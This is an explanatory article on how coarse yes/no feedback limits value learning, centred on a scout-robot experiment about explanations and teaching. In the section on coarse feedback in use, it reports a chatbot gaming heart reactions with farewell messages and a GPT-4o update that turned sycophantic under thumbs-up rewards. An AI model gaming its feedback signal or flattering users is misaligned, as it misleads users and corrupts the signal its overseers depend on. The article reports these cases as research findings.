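# How Coarse Feedback Limits What People Can Teach a Value-Learning System

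## The learner, the teacher and the replies allowed

Value learning is a branch of AI research in which a system infers what a person wants from their behaviour or feedback, so nobody has to write the goal down in advance. Researchers took it up because written goals tend to fail in situations their writers didn't have in mind. People often find it easier to judge a result than to say what they wanted, so much of value learning consists of showing people something and recording their responses. Many systems accept only a yes or a no, which limits how much a person can convey about what they value.

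In a simple example, a robot crosses an unfamiliar building for a user who stays outside. The user wants it to reach the far exit quickly and to explore rooms on the way, but cares more about speed. These priorities can be written as value weights, numbers that measure how much each goal matters, such as 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for exploration. The robot does not have the user's weights, so it starts with a guess of 0.5 for each, plans the best route for that guess, and shows the user a plan with a detour through a side corridor. The user rejects the plan, so the robot raises its estimate of the weight for speed and plans again.

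In this story, the robot is the learner and the user is the teacher. A proposal is a plan or output that the learner shows the teacher for a reply. The feedback channel is the set of replies the teacher can give in one round, which here are accept and reject.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The designer lists the options the person could have picked, then specifies which robot behaviour each one stands for. The second step is necessary because value attaches to what the robot does, so a button press or a sentence has no value until the designer links it to a route or an action.

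A person with an off switch can press it or leave it alone. Pressing it stands for the route so far followed by the robot standing still, and leaving it alone stands for the rest of the planned route. So the learner infers from a press that the person prefers a stopped robot to the route it was on. That preference is a fact about the person's values and can change later plans too.

Accepting or rejecting a single route is harder to interpret than choosing between two. Both routes in a comparison are on the screen, but when a teacher rejects a single route, the designer has to guess what alternative the teacher had in mind. Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong guess about the options leads to wrong conclusions about the values. Their example is a pair of buttons for reward and punishment. Earlier studies had found that people press these according to how well the robot does relative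 to their expectations, so Jeon and colleagues interpret a punishment as a preference for whatever the person had expected, even if the robot never saw it.

On this view, a feedback channel is coarse if its option set contains few possible replies and rich if it contains many. Accepting or rejecting a plan is a choice between two options, as is picking the better of two plans. A grade might offer five options. Someone who corrects a robot by pushing its arm to a new position chooses among all the pushes they could have made. A demonstration is a choice among all the routes the person could have shown, and free text is a choice among all the sentences they could have written.

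Information theory puts a number on the difference. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Two such answers can tell four cases apart and three can tell eight apart, so one reply from *n* options carries at most log₂(*n*) bits. Some worked cases:

| Feedback channel | Possible replies in a round | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject one proposal | 2 | 1 bit |
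| Pick the better of two proposals | 2 | 1 bit |
| Grade a proposal from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Accept or reject each of three proposals | 8 | 3 bits |
| Move one point of a route to any of 100 squares | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| Demonstrate ten moves, four directions each | about 1 million | 20 bits |
| Write ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000 | 10³⁰ | about 100 bits |

These are upper limits, and real replies usually convey much less. The learner gains little from a reply it could already predict, and nothing from a teacher who answers at random. Most of the 100 bits in a ten-word message encode wording, which has no bearing on what the person values.

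A bigger option set doesn't always teach the learner more in practice either. Jeon and colleagues ran simulations on 25-by-25 grids in which a learner had to recover three weights from demonstrations or from comparisons it selected to be informative. Demonstrations narrowed the candidate weights quickly and then stalled. Comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed them further, and a mixture did best. One plausible reason is that many weights share the same best route, so further demonstrations stop separating them, while a well-chosen pair of routes still can. The simulated teacher never made a mistake, though, so the result is more about option sets than about people.

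### The noisy-choice model

To learn anything from a reply, the learner needs some assumption about how teachers choose. The usual one is the noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality: people pick better options more often, but not always, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in value. For accept or reject it gives

P(accept) = exp(βv₁) / (exp(βv₁) + exp(βv₀))

where v₁ is the value to the teacher of including the proposal in the plan and v₀ the value of leaving it out. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, used this form for a team of game robots that learned from the plans their users accepted and rejected.

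Back to the corridor. Score each goal from 0 to 10. With the detour, the route gets 4 for speed and 9 for exploration; without it, 8 and 3. Most work in this area takes the value of a plan to be the weighted sum of such scores, so for this user

v₁ = 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5

v₀ = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5

The detour is worse by one point. With β = 1, the user still accepts it with probability 1 / (1 + e), or about 27%.

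The parameter β sets how closely replies track value. At β = 0 the teacher accepts half the time, whatever the proposal. At β = 3 the chance of accepting this detour drops to about 5%, and it approaches zero as β goes to infinity. Only the difference between v₁ and v₀ matters, so a teacher with a given β errs most often when the two values are close. With β at 1, a detour worse by four points would be accepted less than 2% of the time.

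The user never gives the learner a number, so it runs the formula backwards, inferring the weights only from how likely they make the user's replies. Suppose it has just two hypotheses, the true weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and its starting guess of 0.5 and 0.5, and treats them as equally likely. Under the even weights, the detour is better by one point, which is why the robot proposed it, and the chance of a rejection is 27%. Under the true weights, that chance is 73%. After one rejection, Bayes' rule therefore gives the true weights a probability of 73%. A second rejection of a similar detour would raise that to 88%.

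Jeon and colleagues offer a derivation of the exponential odds in the noisy-choice formula. They consider a person who settles for good enough, and whose choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice would fit that description. The noisy-choice formula is the one that assumes nothing further (technically, the one with maximum entropy), with a lower β for a person who falls further short.

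That makes the formula a reasonable default, but not a finding about people. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that people are biased as well as noisy, differ in personality and expertise, and change during the interaction as they learn or get tired. They think researchers still use simple models mainly because they keep the learning problem tractable. This matters because a learner can average out noise over many rounds, but not a habit. If our user turns down every first proposal out of caution, the robot will mistake the refusals for a preference for speed.

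### Where coarse feedback is in use

Comparisons are the standard form of feedback for training language models. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a second network that predicts these picks, and use its scores to train the language model. According to a survey preprint, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), most large-scale pipelines still rely mainly on these comparisons. They are cheap to collect, but they record only which answer the annotator preferred, not by how much, and they combine facts, style and safety in a single verdict.

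Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call pairwise comparison "a very limited way to provide feedback" and want designers to allow much more. But they also say that, although people benefit from a channel that lets them express a lot, the learner needs input that someone knows how to turn into an update. A click is easier to turn into an update than a remark about where the blankets go.

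Chat products collect even less informative feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave on a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, and the training data counted every message without a heart as a zero. A choice between a heart and no heart can carry at most one bit, but because hearts are so rare, the average message carries at most about 0.011 bits. Meta can make up for this by using a million examples, but one person teaching one robot can't provide that many.

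In a live test, the version of the chatbot trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. But users often leave a heart when a friendly conversation is ending, and when Han and colleagues pushed the training too far, the model began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The company wanted to learn what users found satisfying, but the hearts partly reflected when users tend to press the button.

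In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. A thumbs-up does not show whether a user found an answer correct or just liked hearing it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Its early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes had combined to cause the shift, and that user feedback had probably amplified it because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

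In robotics, people often give feedback through a pair of buttons. Kate Candon, a doctoral student at Yale, describes this set-up in AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), where a person watches the robot and presses "good job" or "bad job". Her group found that people playing a video game alongside a small humanoid robot barely used the buttons because they were busy with the game. They still gave plenty of other signals, such as facial expressions, that could not be captured by the buttons. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, list earlier systems from the 2010s that learned Pac-Man and simple navigation from a human critic's verdicts.

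### What the teacher may or may not understand

The teacher described so far knows what they want and can see the available options, but a teacher can be well or badly informed about three separate things.

In an experiment, researchers can give people a set of weights to act on. Outside the laboratory, people have to teach their own values, and few could say whether exploration is worth 0.3 or 0.4 to them. They may not have decided.

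The user may also be unsure what a proposal would do. They may know that they prefer speed and still not know whether the side corridor adds two minutes or twenty. In the formula, knowing what a proposal would do means knowing the scores that go into v₁ and v₀.

The learner also has a current estimate of the teacher's values. For example, the robot's estimate for speed might be 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. From here on, "understanding the learner" means knowing this estimate. Yuan and colleagues use separate symbols for the user's true values, the robots' estimate of those values, and the user's estimate of the robots' estimate.

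The last two are distinct, though both are part of understanding the robot. The noisy-choice formula includes the teacher's weights and the proposal's effects, but not the learner's estimate of those weights. A teacher who simply judges the proposed plan can therefore answer well without knowing that estimate.

Knowing the learner's estimate matters when the teacher chooses a reply for its effect on that estimate. Suppose the robot has overshot and now puts speed at 0.9, above the true 0.7. It proposes skipping the next corridor, which, as before, is worth 6.5 to the user, while exploring it is worth 5.5. A user who judges only the plan will probably accept. But accepting gives the robot more evidence for speed, which pushes its estimate even higher. A user who knew about the overshoot might reject the plan they prefer and take a worse route this time to bring the estimate back down.

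The robot's explanations can tell the user about the proposal ("This corridor will take four minutes") or about the learner ("I chose this corridor because I think exploration matters to you as much as speed"). Either might improve the user's replies, but an experimenter who provides both together will have trouble telling which one helped.

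## An experiment in which better-informed users taught no better

Yuan and colleagues published their experiment with a team of game robots in *Science Robotics* in July 2022. They wanted robots that could learn what a user values within a single task, from a handful of replies, and explain themselves well enough for the user to follow what they had learned. Longer explanations helped users better understand what the robots had learned, but the robots did not learn detectably more from those users than from users who had read one short sentence per proposal.

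### The scout game

The user commands three robot scouts that have to find a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 tiles, from the bottom right corner to the top left. The map starts blank, and a scout uncovers a tile by moving close to it. Along the way, the scouts can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating devices that may be bombs, exploring tiles and collecting gold bricks. Each goal has a value weight, and the four weights sum to 1.

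Only the user knew these weights. The experimenters assigned each participant one of seven sets at random, instead of using the participant's own values, and kept it on the screen as the mission. Four sets had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one gave weight to everything except gold. The user could not enter the map or steer a scout, so the user and the scouts depended on each other.

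In every round, each of the three scouts proposed a route and the user accepted or rejected each one, so there were eight possible replies. If the user accepted a route, the scout followed it as far as the terrain allowed. If the user rejected it, the scout made a new plan from its updated weights and went ahead without asking again. Yuan and colleagues allowed only one set of proposals per round because a user who could keep rejecting routes until the right one came up would in effect be driving the robots by remote control.

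The scouts always proposed the best plan under their current estimate of the weights. A learner built only to gather information would instead propose the routes whose acceptance it could least predict. Gao (2022), in *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration*, a dissertation by one of the study's lead authors, explains the choice. The most informative proposal is usually the one the robot is least sure about, and a robot that keeps making such proposals looks unreliable. Proposing the best plan also helps the user infer the scouts' current estimate. If all three routes bypass the suspicious devices and the mission is mostly about devices, the user can see that the scouts have the weights wrong.

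### How the scouts learned

The scouts began every game with a weight of 0.25 on each goal. They first interpreted each reply literally, as a judgment of a route, using the noisy-choice model.

Let w be the scouts' current list of four weights. For proposal i, let dᵢ list how much including that route changes the team's score on each goal, and let pᵢ be the chance of acceptance that the noisy-choice model gives under w. Write mᵢ = 1 if the user accepts and mᵢ = 0 if the user rejects. The literal update then comes to

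w ← w + ηβ Σ (mᵢ − pᵢ) dᵢ

where the sum runs over the three proposals, β is the parameter of the noisy-choice model, and η sets the size of the step. The term mᵢ − pᵢ measures surprise. If pᵢ was already close to 1, an acceptance hardly moves the weights. A rejection of the same route moves them a long way, away from whatever the route was good at. After each step the scouts correct the weights so that they stay positive and still sum to 1.

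Suppose a route gains two points for time and loses one point each for exploration and gold. Under equal weights, the gains and losses cancel, so p is 0.5. With β = 1 and η = 0.1 (numbers chosen for illustration), accepting the route raises the weight on time from 0.25 to 0.35 and lowers the weights on exploration and gold to 0.20 each. Rejecting it lowers the weight on time to 0.15 and raises the other two to 0.30 each. The weight on devices does not change because the route does not affect devices.

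Up to this point the scouts treat the user as someone who judges routes. Yuan and colleagues added a further step that treats the user as a teacher, who picks whichever of the eight replies will do most to correct the scouts. For each possible reply r, the scouts work out the weights w(r) that the literal update would produce. They then assume that a helpful teacher whose true weights are w* sends r with a probability proportional to

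exp(−β₂ ‖w(r) − w*‖²)

The double bars stand for distance. The teacher is more likely to give a reply the closer it would bring the scouts to the truth. The parameter β₂ sets how consistently the teacher picks the reply that would bring them closest.

The paper's first author derives the combined rule step by step in his dissertation (Yuan (2022), in *Communicative Learning*). The scouts look for weights that make the reply likely both as a judgement of the routes and as a piece of teaching, so they maximise the product of the two probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the literal update gains an extra term:

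w ← w + ηg(r) + 2β₂η² (g(r) − ḡ)

Here g(r) is the direction of the literal update for the reply the user sent, and ḡ is the average direction over all eight replies, each weighted by its probability of coming from a helpful teacher.

To compute those probabilities, the scouts need the true weights w*, which they are still trying to find. They use the result of the literal update instead, which makes whatever reply they received look like the best one available. For each proposal, the extra term therefore pushes the weights in the same direction as the literal update. In the example above, with β₂ set to 5, an acceptance moves the weight on time to about 0.44 instead of 0.35.

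So in this game, assuming that the user is being helpful means giving each verdict more weight. The scouts did this for everyone, including any user who was just saying which routes they liked. Every group played with the full rule, so the experiment can't show what the extra step contributed. Yuan compared the more general algorithm behind it with a simpler learner, but in a separate study with human teachers.

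Robotics papers often describe this kind of learner as having a theory of mind, meaning a model of what someone else wants and believes. Yuan and colleagues use the term for the scouts, with the literal update as level 1 and reading the user as a teacher as level 2. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) covers the scout game.

### What each group saw

The participants were psychology students at two University of California campuses, who played in a web browser for course credit. They had to pass a test on the game's rules before playing. The experimenters randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

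In the proposals-only group, users saw each route drawn on the map with a line of text such as "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory." In the brief-explanation group, the line also gave the route's main benefit, for example that it ranked in the top 1% of sampled routes for saving time. The full-explanation group saw that line plus a panel describing each route's benefits and drawbacks. One message explained that Scout 1 was trying to save time and so would explore less of the map and collect less gold. The panel also showed how the scouts' weights were changing.

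These texts varied within each group. Users rated their satisfaction after every round, and the system used the ratings to choose among sentence templates. It also shortened messages it had already given. But the learning algorithm and the eight replies were the same for all three groups.

Every two rounds, users set four sliders to show what they thought the scouts' current estimates of the weights were. This directly measured how well users understood the scouts. Every five rounds, they also answered two trust questions, about how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought a harmful outcome was. The scouts did not receive either set of answers.

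Yuan and colleagues scored the results with Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Without ties, tau is the share of the six pairs formed by the four goals that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.5 therefore means the rankings agree on three quarters of the pairs, compared with half for guessing. They calculated one tau between the scouts' estimate and the true weights, and another between the users' sliders and the scouts' estimate.

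### What the scouts learned and what the users learned

| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' tau with the true weights | about 0.2 | about 0.4 | about 0.5 |
| Users' accuracy about the scouts' weights | no improvement during the game | improved | improved, and higher than with brief explanations |
| Average rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average minutes of play | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

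The scouts put about 60% of pairs in the right order with no explanations, 70% with brief ones and 75% with full ones. Scouts in all three groups ended the game significantly better aligned than they started, and explanations of either length made a clear difference. The scouts' tau did not differ significantly between brief and full explanations.

Users' knowledge of the scouts followed a different pattern. From the middle of the game onwards, the full-explanation group estimated the scouts' weights better than the brief-explanation group did, with p-values between 0.019 and 0.031. The published test statistics imply a moderate gap of roughly half a standard deviation, but none of the three p-values would pass the stricter threshold of 0.017 set by a simple correction for three comparisons. The full-explanation group's advantage over the proposals-only group was about twice as large, and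 the evidence for it was very strong. The brief-explanation group estimated the weights better than the proposals-only group only at the very end.

The scouts' estimates had levelled off by about the fourth round, a quarter of the way through, and by then the groups already differed strongly in how well their scouts had learned. Yuan and colleagues report differences in how well users understood the scouts only from the halfway point. So the users with explanations were teaching better before they had shown any better knowledge of what the scouts believed. Users had answered the slider question only about twice by the fourth round, so the study could easily have missed a small early difference. Still, the timing fits poorly with the idea that explanations improved the teaching by helping users understand the learner better.

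The scouts' ranking of the goals also got no closer to the truth over the last three quarters of the game, even though users kept accepting and rejecting proposals for about a dozen more rounds. The choice of proposals may be part of the reason. Scouts that always propose their current best plan can settle on a set of routes that the user finds acceptable, and more acceptances of similar routes would not reveal which minor goals they had ranked in the wrong order.

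Trust did not differ between the groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest this was because the scouts in every group always reached the far corner in the end and had little chance of making a catastrophic mistake.

Rounds with full explanations took about two minutes on average, compared with a little over 80 seconds in each of the other two groups.

### Why better understanding might not have helped

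Yuan and colleagues offer two conjectures. Reading messages from three scouts and analysing a map may have left users with too little attention to use the extra detail. Or the game may have been too easy. With only eight possible replies, a user may be able to find the best one with a limited understanding of the scouts and the routes, and understanding more would then not change what the scouts learn.

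Users in the full-explanation group set their sliders more accurately, so they must have absorbed some of the detail. If their attention ran out, it did so between learning what the scouts believed and working out which reply would correct them. That is plausible, since doing this properly would mean imagining how the scouts would respond to each of eight replies. But the experimenters did not measure mental effort, and people with more to read would be expected to take longer over each round whether or not they felt overloaded.

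The experiment did not test whether having only eight replies held informed users back, because every group had the same eight. A test would have to vary the feedback channel along with the explanations. Half of each group could have kept the accept and reject buttons while the other half graded each route from 1 to 5. If the shortage of replies held informed users back, people given full explanations should teach better than those given brief ones when they grade routes, but not when they press buttons. If users lacked attention, grading should give informed users no such advantage, and might make things worse by adding another decision.

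Another, simpler possibility is that users weren't trying to teach in the sense the algorithm assumed. The scout would follow any route the user accepted, so a user who cared about the mission had good reason just to accept good routes and reject bad ones. Like the user in the corridor example who judges only the plan, someone who replies this way doesn't need the scouts' current estimate, however well they know it. Yuan and colleagues assumed that people who know a robot is learning tend to give helpful, instructive feedback, but they did not check whether these users chose any reply for what it would teach the scouts.

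### How far the result can be trusted

The claim that full explanations taught the scouts no better than brief ones rests on a difference that was not statistically significant. The journal article reports "no difference" between the two groups, while Yuan and Gao write more carefully in their dissertations that there was no *significant* difference. Such a test can miss a real effect, and the reported average was higher for full explanations (0.5) than for brief ones (0.4).

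The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large a difference the test could have missed. If tau started at zero in every game, as the scouts' equal starting weights suggest, the reported statistics imply a standard deviation of just under 0.3 within each of the two explanation groups. With 45 people in each group, an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is about 0.17 or more. The observed gap was about 0.1, half of what brief explanations gained over none. If a gap of that size were real, a study of this size would miss it more often than not. To show that the two kinds of explanation are equally good, the experimenters would have needed to decide in advance the largest gap they would treat as negligible, and then test whether the data ruled out a larger one.

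The way the experimenters removed outliers adds to the uncertainty. Of the 167 students who passed the rules test, they excluded 19 who failed an attention check during play, which is normal and left 148. They then removed another 13 whose alignment scores, at one or more checkpoints in the game, fell more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the scores. This left exactly 45 people per group, but it meant excluding people based on the outcome the study set out to measure.

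The losses were also uneven, at 7 of 52 people with full explanations, 4 of 49 with none and 2 of 47 with brief ones. If the long panel overwhelmed a few users so badly that their scouts learned the wrong priorities, this rule would tend to exclude those users, whose results would best support the conjecture about attention. The rule could also have excluded users who did unusually well. In either case, it narrows the spread of scores and makes the remaining differences look more reliable than they were.

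Another difficulty is that the explanations mixed information about the proposal with information about the learner. Without an explanation, users saw a line on a partly uncovered map and had to work out what it was for. The brief explanation told them in one sentence which goal the route served. That is mainly knowledge about the proposal, which someone needs in order to judge a route, and it may account for most of the jump from 0.2 to 0.4. The sentence also revealed something about the learner, because a scout that offers its fastest route presumably puts a high weight on time. Full explanations added the route's costs, which are about the proposal, and the changes in the scouts' weights, which are about the learner. No group got only one kind of information, so the experiment does not show what either kind would have done alone.

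The learning rule may have contributed to the poor result without explanations. Its extra step assumes that the user can anticipate how each reply will shift the scouts' estimate, which requires some idea of what that estimate is. The proposals-only group had little idea of it, and their slider answers did not improve over the game, but the scouts still amplified their replies. Some of the gap between 0.2 and 0.4 could therefore come from the scouts inferring too much from the replies, in addition to any difference in the replies themselves.

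Kendall's tau is also a blunt measure because it compares only the order of the goals. Scouts that put time first with a weight of 0.3 score the same as scouts that put it first with 0.9, as long as the rest of the order agrees. If full explanations helped users convey how much more one goal mattered than another, tau would not show it. Two of the seven missions also gave two goals equal weight, which can keep tau below 1 even when the estimate is good, so it is safer to compare the groups with each other than with a perfect score. Yuan and colleagues left it to later work to test whether closer agreement on values leads to better missions.

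The result may also not carry over to people who are unsure of their own weights, because every participant could see the right weights on the screen. Explanations might help such people more than they helped these students, or confuse them more.

### Later work and open data

Some of the researchers have since worked with richer feedback. *Science Robotics* lists several authors as affiliated with the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. A later project from that institute, *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, equips household robots with large language models and has them learn people's preferences from feedback that includes direct instructions. The task, the learner and the feedback channel all differ from those in the scout game, so success with the household robots would not show that the scouts' users had too few ways to reply.

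Yuan and colleagues made their data public in August 2022 as *Dataset from: In-situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022), so other researchers can re-examine the original result. If the dataset includes the 13 people removed as outliers, a re-analysis could put them back and report the difference between brief and full explanations with a margin of error. Researchers might also be able to check whether users ever rejected a route that suited their mission, which would be a sign that they were choosing replies for their effect on the scouts. Only a new experiment could settle whether a wider choice of replies would have let the better-informed users teach more, since nobody in this one had more than eight.

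## Three views of what limits the teaching

Researchers who study feedback disagree about what limits a teacher. Some think a few kinds of simple reply are enough if the learner collects plenty of them. Others think the limit is the feedback channel, because a yes or a no leaves out things the learner needs to know. Still others think it is the teacher's understanding, because people can't correct a mistake they can't see. Most of them were writing about other systems, such as simulated robots, chatbots and email filters, but their arguments apply to the scouts too.

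### Few replies are enough

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate or describe. Few of us could steer a one-legged robot through a backflip, but most could say which of two attempts looks better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built on this ability in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, one of the founding papers of the comparison method that developers now use for language models.

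Christiano and colleagues showed raters pairs of clips from video games or simulated robots, each a second or two long, and asked them to pick the better one. Raters could also call the pair equal or decline to compare it. The researchers preferred comparisons to scores because they found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them. To give a clip 6 out of 10, a rater has to remember what earned a 6 an hour ago, which isn't necessary when choosing between two clips.

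The raters were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of the task and knew nothing about the algorithm. They only had to judge what was on the screen, because the learner tracked its own uncertainty. It did this by training several reward models and selecting the pairs on which their predictions differed most. This method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

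Simple replies are also quick and cheap to collect. The average answer took three to five seconds, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A richer reply is therefore worth collecting only if it teaches the learner more than all the comparisons a person could have made in the same time.

One person with one robot won't give 5,000 replies, so this argument needs a further assumption to apply to the scout game. Yuan and colleagues offer one when they conjecture that eight possible replies were too few for better understanding to matter. The corridor robot shows how this could work. With the scores used earlier, it proposes the detour only if its estimate of the weight on speed is below 0.6. The true weight is 0.7, so a user who knows what the detour would do can tell from the proposal alone that the estimate is too low, and should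 reject it. That reply is right whether the estimate is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.55, so knowing the estimate more exactly would not change the reply and could not change what the robot learns.

Finer replies might even do harm. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) consider graded comparisons, where people say whether they prefer an option strongly or slightly. They prove that, with enough answers, a simple tally can recover the true ranking more accurately if it ignores the grades and counts only which option each person preferred. The intuition is that people vary in how strongly they express their preferences, which adds noise when the goal is only to recover the ranking.

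The proof, though, makes the strong assumption that once a person has picked a side, the strength of preference they report is unrelated to how much better the option really is. Xu and colleagues also limit their claim to rankings and accept that plain choices lose information about strength. If one person strongly prefers the first option and another slightly prefers the second, plain choices record a tie.

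### The channel is the limit

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) starts from that lost information. An ordinal reply gives only the order of two options. In the paper's example, a developer has to choose between two versions of a chatbot. The first corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 points to the developer. The second improves the style of two unrelated answers, worth 0.2 points each. If annotators compare the versions prompt by prompt, the second version wins two to one.

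Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm relying only on comparisons of this kind can always choose the model the developer would most prefer, however many comparisons it has. The size of a preference is not statistically identifiable from these comparisons, meaning that even an unlimited number would not determine it. A better-informed teacher would not help either, because someone who knows exactly how much the medical error matters presses the same button as someone who has only a vague idea.

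Whitfill and Slocum argue that the noisy-choice model does not remove this limit. The model lets a learner estimate the size of a difference in value from how often people choose each option. But nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the frequencies make the two improvements look equally important. Most real datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, which gives no frequency at all.

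This argument is weaker for the scouts than for chatbots. An annotator who compares two answers to one prompt never has to weigh that prompt against another. A robot's route combines several goals, so someone who rejects a detour is weighing exploration against speed. Feedback on varied routes can therefore reveal something about the relative weights of those goals that feedback on separate prompts can't reveal about the prompts.

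A yes or a no also leaves out the reason for a preference. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough to store toys. In every comparison, the person sees a large red box and a small blue one, and chooses the large red one. The learner can predict all these choices by preferring red. Given a large blue box and a small red one, it might then pick the red one, which is too small. A short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box", would show the learner that size mattered.

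A single comparison between a large blue box and a small red one would also show whether colour or size was the reason for the person's choice. The channel view therefore needs the further premise that the learner often can't arrange the right comparison. It may not have identified colour and size as the features to separate, and real scenes have many more than two features. The person already knows the reason and could state it in a few words.

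Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, add that a verdict does not show how to improve. Their system revises a text, a drawing or a molecule using written criticism as well as a choice between the old and new versions. They compare written feedback to a gradient, which gives the direction of steepest improvement. With verdicts alone, a system has to try a change to find out whether it helps, and this search gets slower as the number of things that could change grows. A comment such as "make sure the legs are connected to the body" specifies what to change.

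The comparison with gradients is partly a metaphor. Lee and colleagues prove that written feedback avoids this slowdown, but only under idealised assumptions, and they admit that real comments are approximate and sometimes contradictory. Their evaluators were language models and software, so the experiments didn't test whether people would write equally useful comments. Their system is also designed to produce a better object, which doesn't require working out anyone's value weights.

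A grade would not solve the problem they describe. Stanford AI Lab's blog post on the same work, *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, describes a judge who likes a cake's chocolate topping but wants far more cherries, and writes down only "4/5". The baker learns that this cake beat one with a 3, but learns nothing about the cherries. The judge has already worked out what was wrong, so writing it down takes little extra effort.

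### The teacher's understanding is the limit

Being able to give detailed feedback is not much use to someone who doesn't know what needs correcting. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an engineer called Alice, whose email program sorts messages into folders. She wants messages from her colleague Bob to go to the sports folder if they mention hockey and to the project folder if they are about work. If she moves one of his hockey messages to the sports folder, the program might learn to put messages about hockey there, or to put all of Bob's messages there. Alice can't tell which rule it has learned until it misfiles another message.

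Kulesza and colleagues propose that the program show Alice the words behind each decision, and that she correct it by adding or removing words. They call this explanatory debugging. They argue that people who get no explanation still form a theory of how the system works, and that a wrong theory leads them to act in ways that don't help. They also cite earlier work in which people with a more accurate picture of a system controlled it better.

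Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, make a similar argument for value learning in general. The best teacher chooses actions based on what they will teach the learner, which requires tracking what the learner believes. People have limited memory and attention, so they may find this hard or even impossible. The learner should therefore show people its current estimate, so that they can see what it is missing and teach that. Sanneman and Shah (2023) later named this approach in *Transparent Value Alignment*.

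A learner could show its estimate by listing the value weights, or by demonstrating the behaviour that follows from them. Sanneman and Shah warn that a person may understand every weight and still be unable to predict what the robot will do. They also expect people to understand less while doing another task, which resembles the suggestion that the scouts' users ran out of attention.

Their 2021 paper assumes, however, that people who understand the learner better will also teach it better. It proposes four tests of understanding, such as asking people to pick the route the robot would consider best, but none measures whether people then teach the robot more. The scout experiment casts doubt on this assumption, because its users gained understanding without any detectable gain in teaching. Even so, Yuan and colleagues partly share the view. They think explanations helped users understand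 the scouts' current estimate and so respond better, at least compared with no explanation.

Kulesza and colleagues expect people to ignore explanations when the benefit of reading them is unclear, which may explain the scout result. They therefore want people to correct the explanation itself. The scouts' users could read about the weights but not change them. Explanatory debugging would have let them correct the weights directly, although that would also have widened the feedback channel.

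### Where the views fit together and where they differ

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Yes-or-no answers may be enough to recover how someone ranks their goals, but not how much more one goal matters to them than another. Xu and colleagues could then be right about rankings, and Whitfill and Slocum about trade-offs.

The channel and the teacher's understanding can also both limit the teaching. Alice has to see that the program is relying on Bob's name and have a way to tell it to stop. Improving only one might achieve very little. Kulesza and colleagues gave people both, so we can't tell from success with their system which one mattered.

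The learner can take on some of the teacher's burden. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu note that people's demonstrations may neglect features that matter to them, for example because of mental load. Their framework detects those features itself, so people don't have to find the gaps in their teaching unaided.

The views predict different results for an experiment that varies both the channel and the explanations. Suppose teachers start with accept and reject buttons and already know what each proposal would do, so that explanations only add information about what the learner believes. The predictions for the learner's accuracy are then:

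| View | Wider channel only | Explanations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few replies are enough | Little change, or a loss if richer replies are noisier | Little change | Little change, or the same loss |
| The channel is the limit | Clear gain | Little change | About the same gain as from the wider channel alone |
| The teacher's understanding is the limit | Little change | Clear gain | At least the gain from explanations alone |
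| Channel and understanding both limit | Small gain | Small gain | Much larger gain |

The scout game's comparison of brief and full explanations comes closest to the "explanations only" column, and its result fits both of the first two rows. The scouts' rankings still contained errors, which makes it harder to believe that the replies were enough, although the missions with tied goals may account for some of those errors.

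The choice of accuracy measure could also affect which view seems right. Whitfill and Slocum expect richer replies to improve the sizes of the weights, which Kendall's tau doesn't measure, so a fair test would need a second measure that does.

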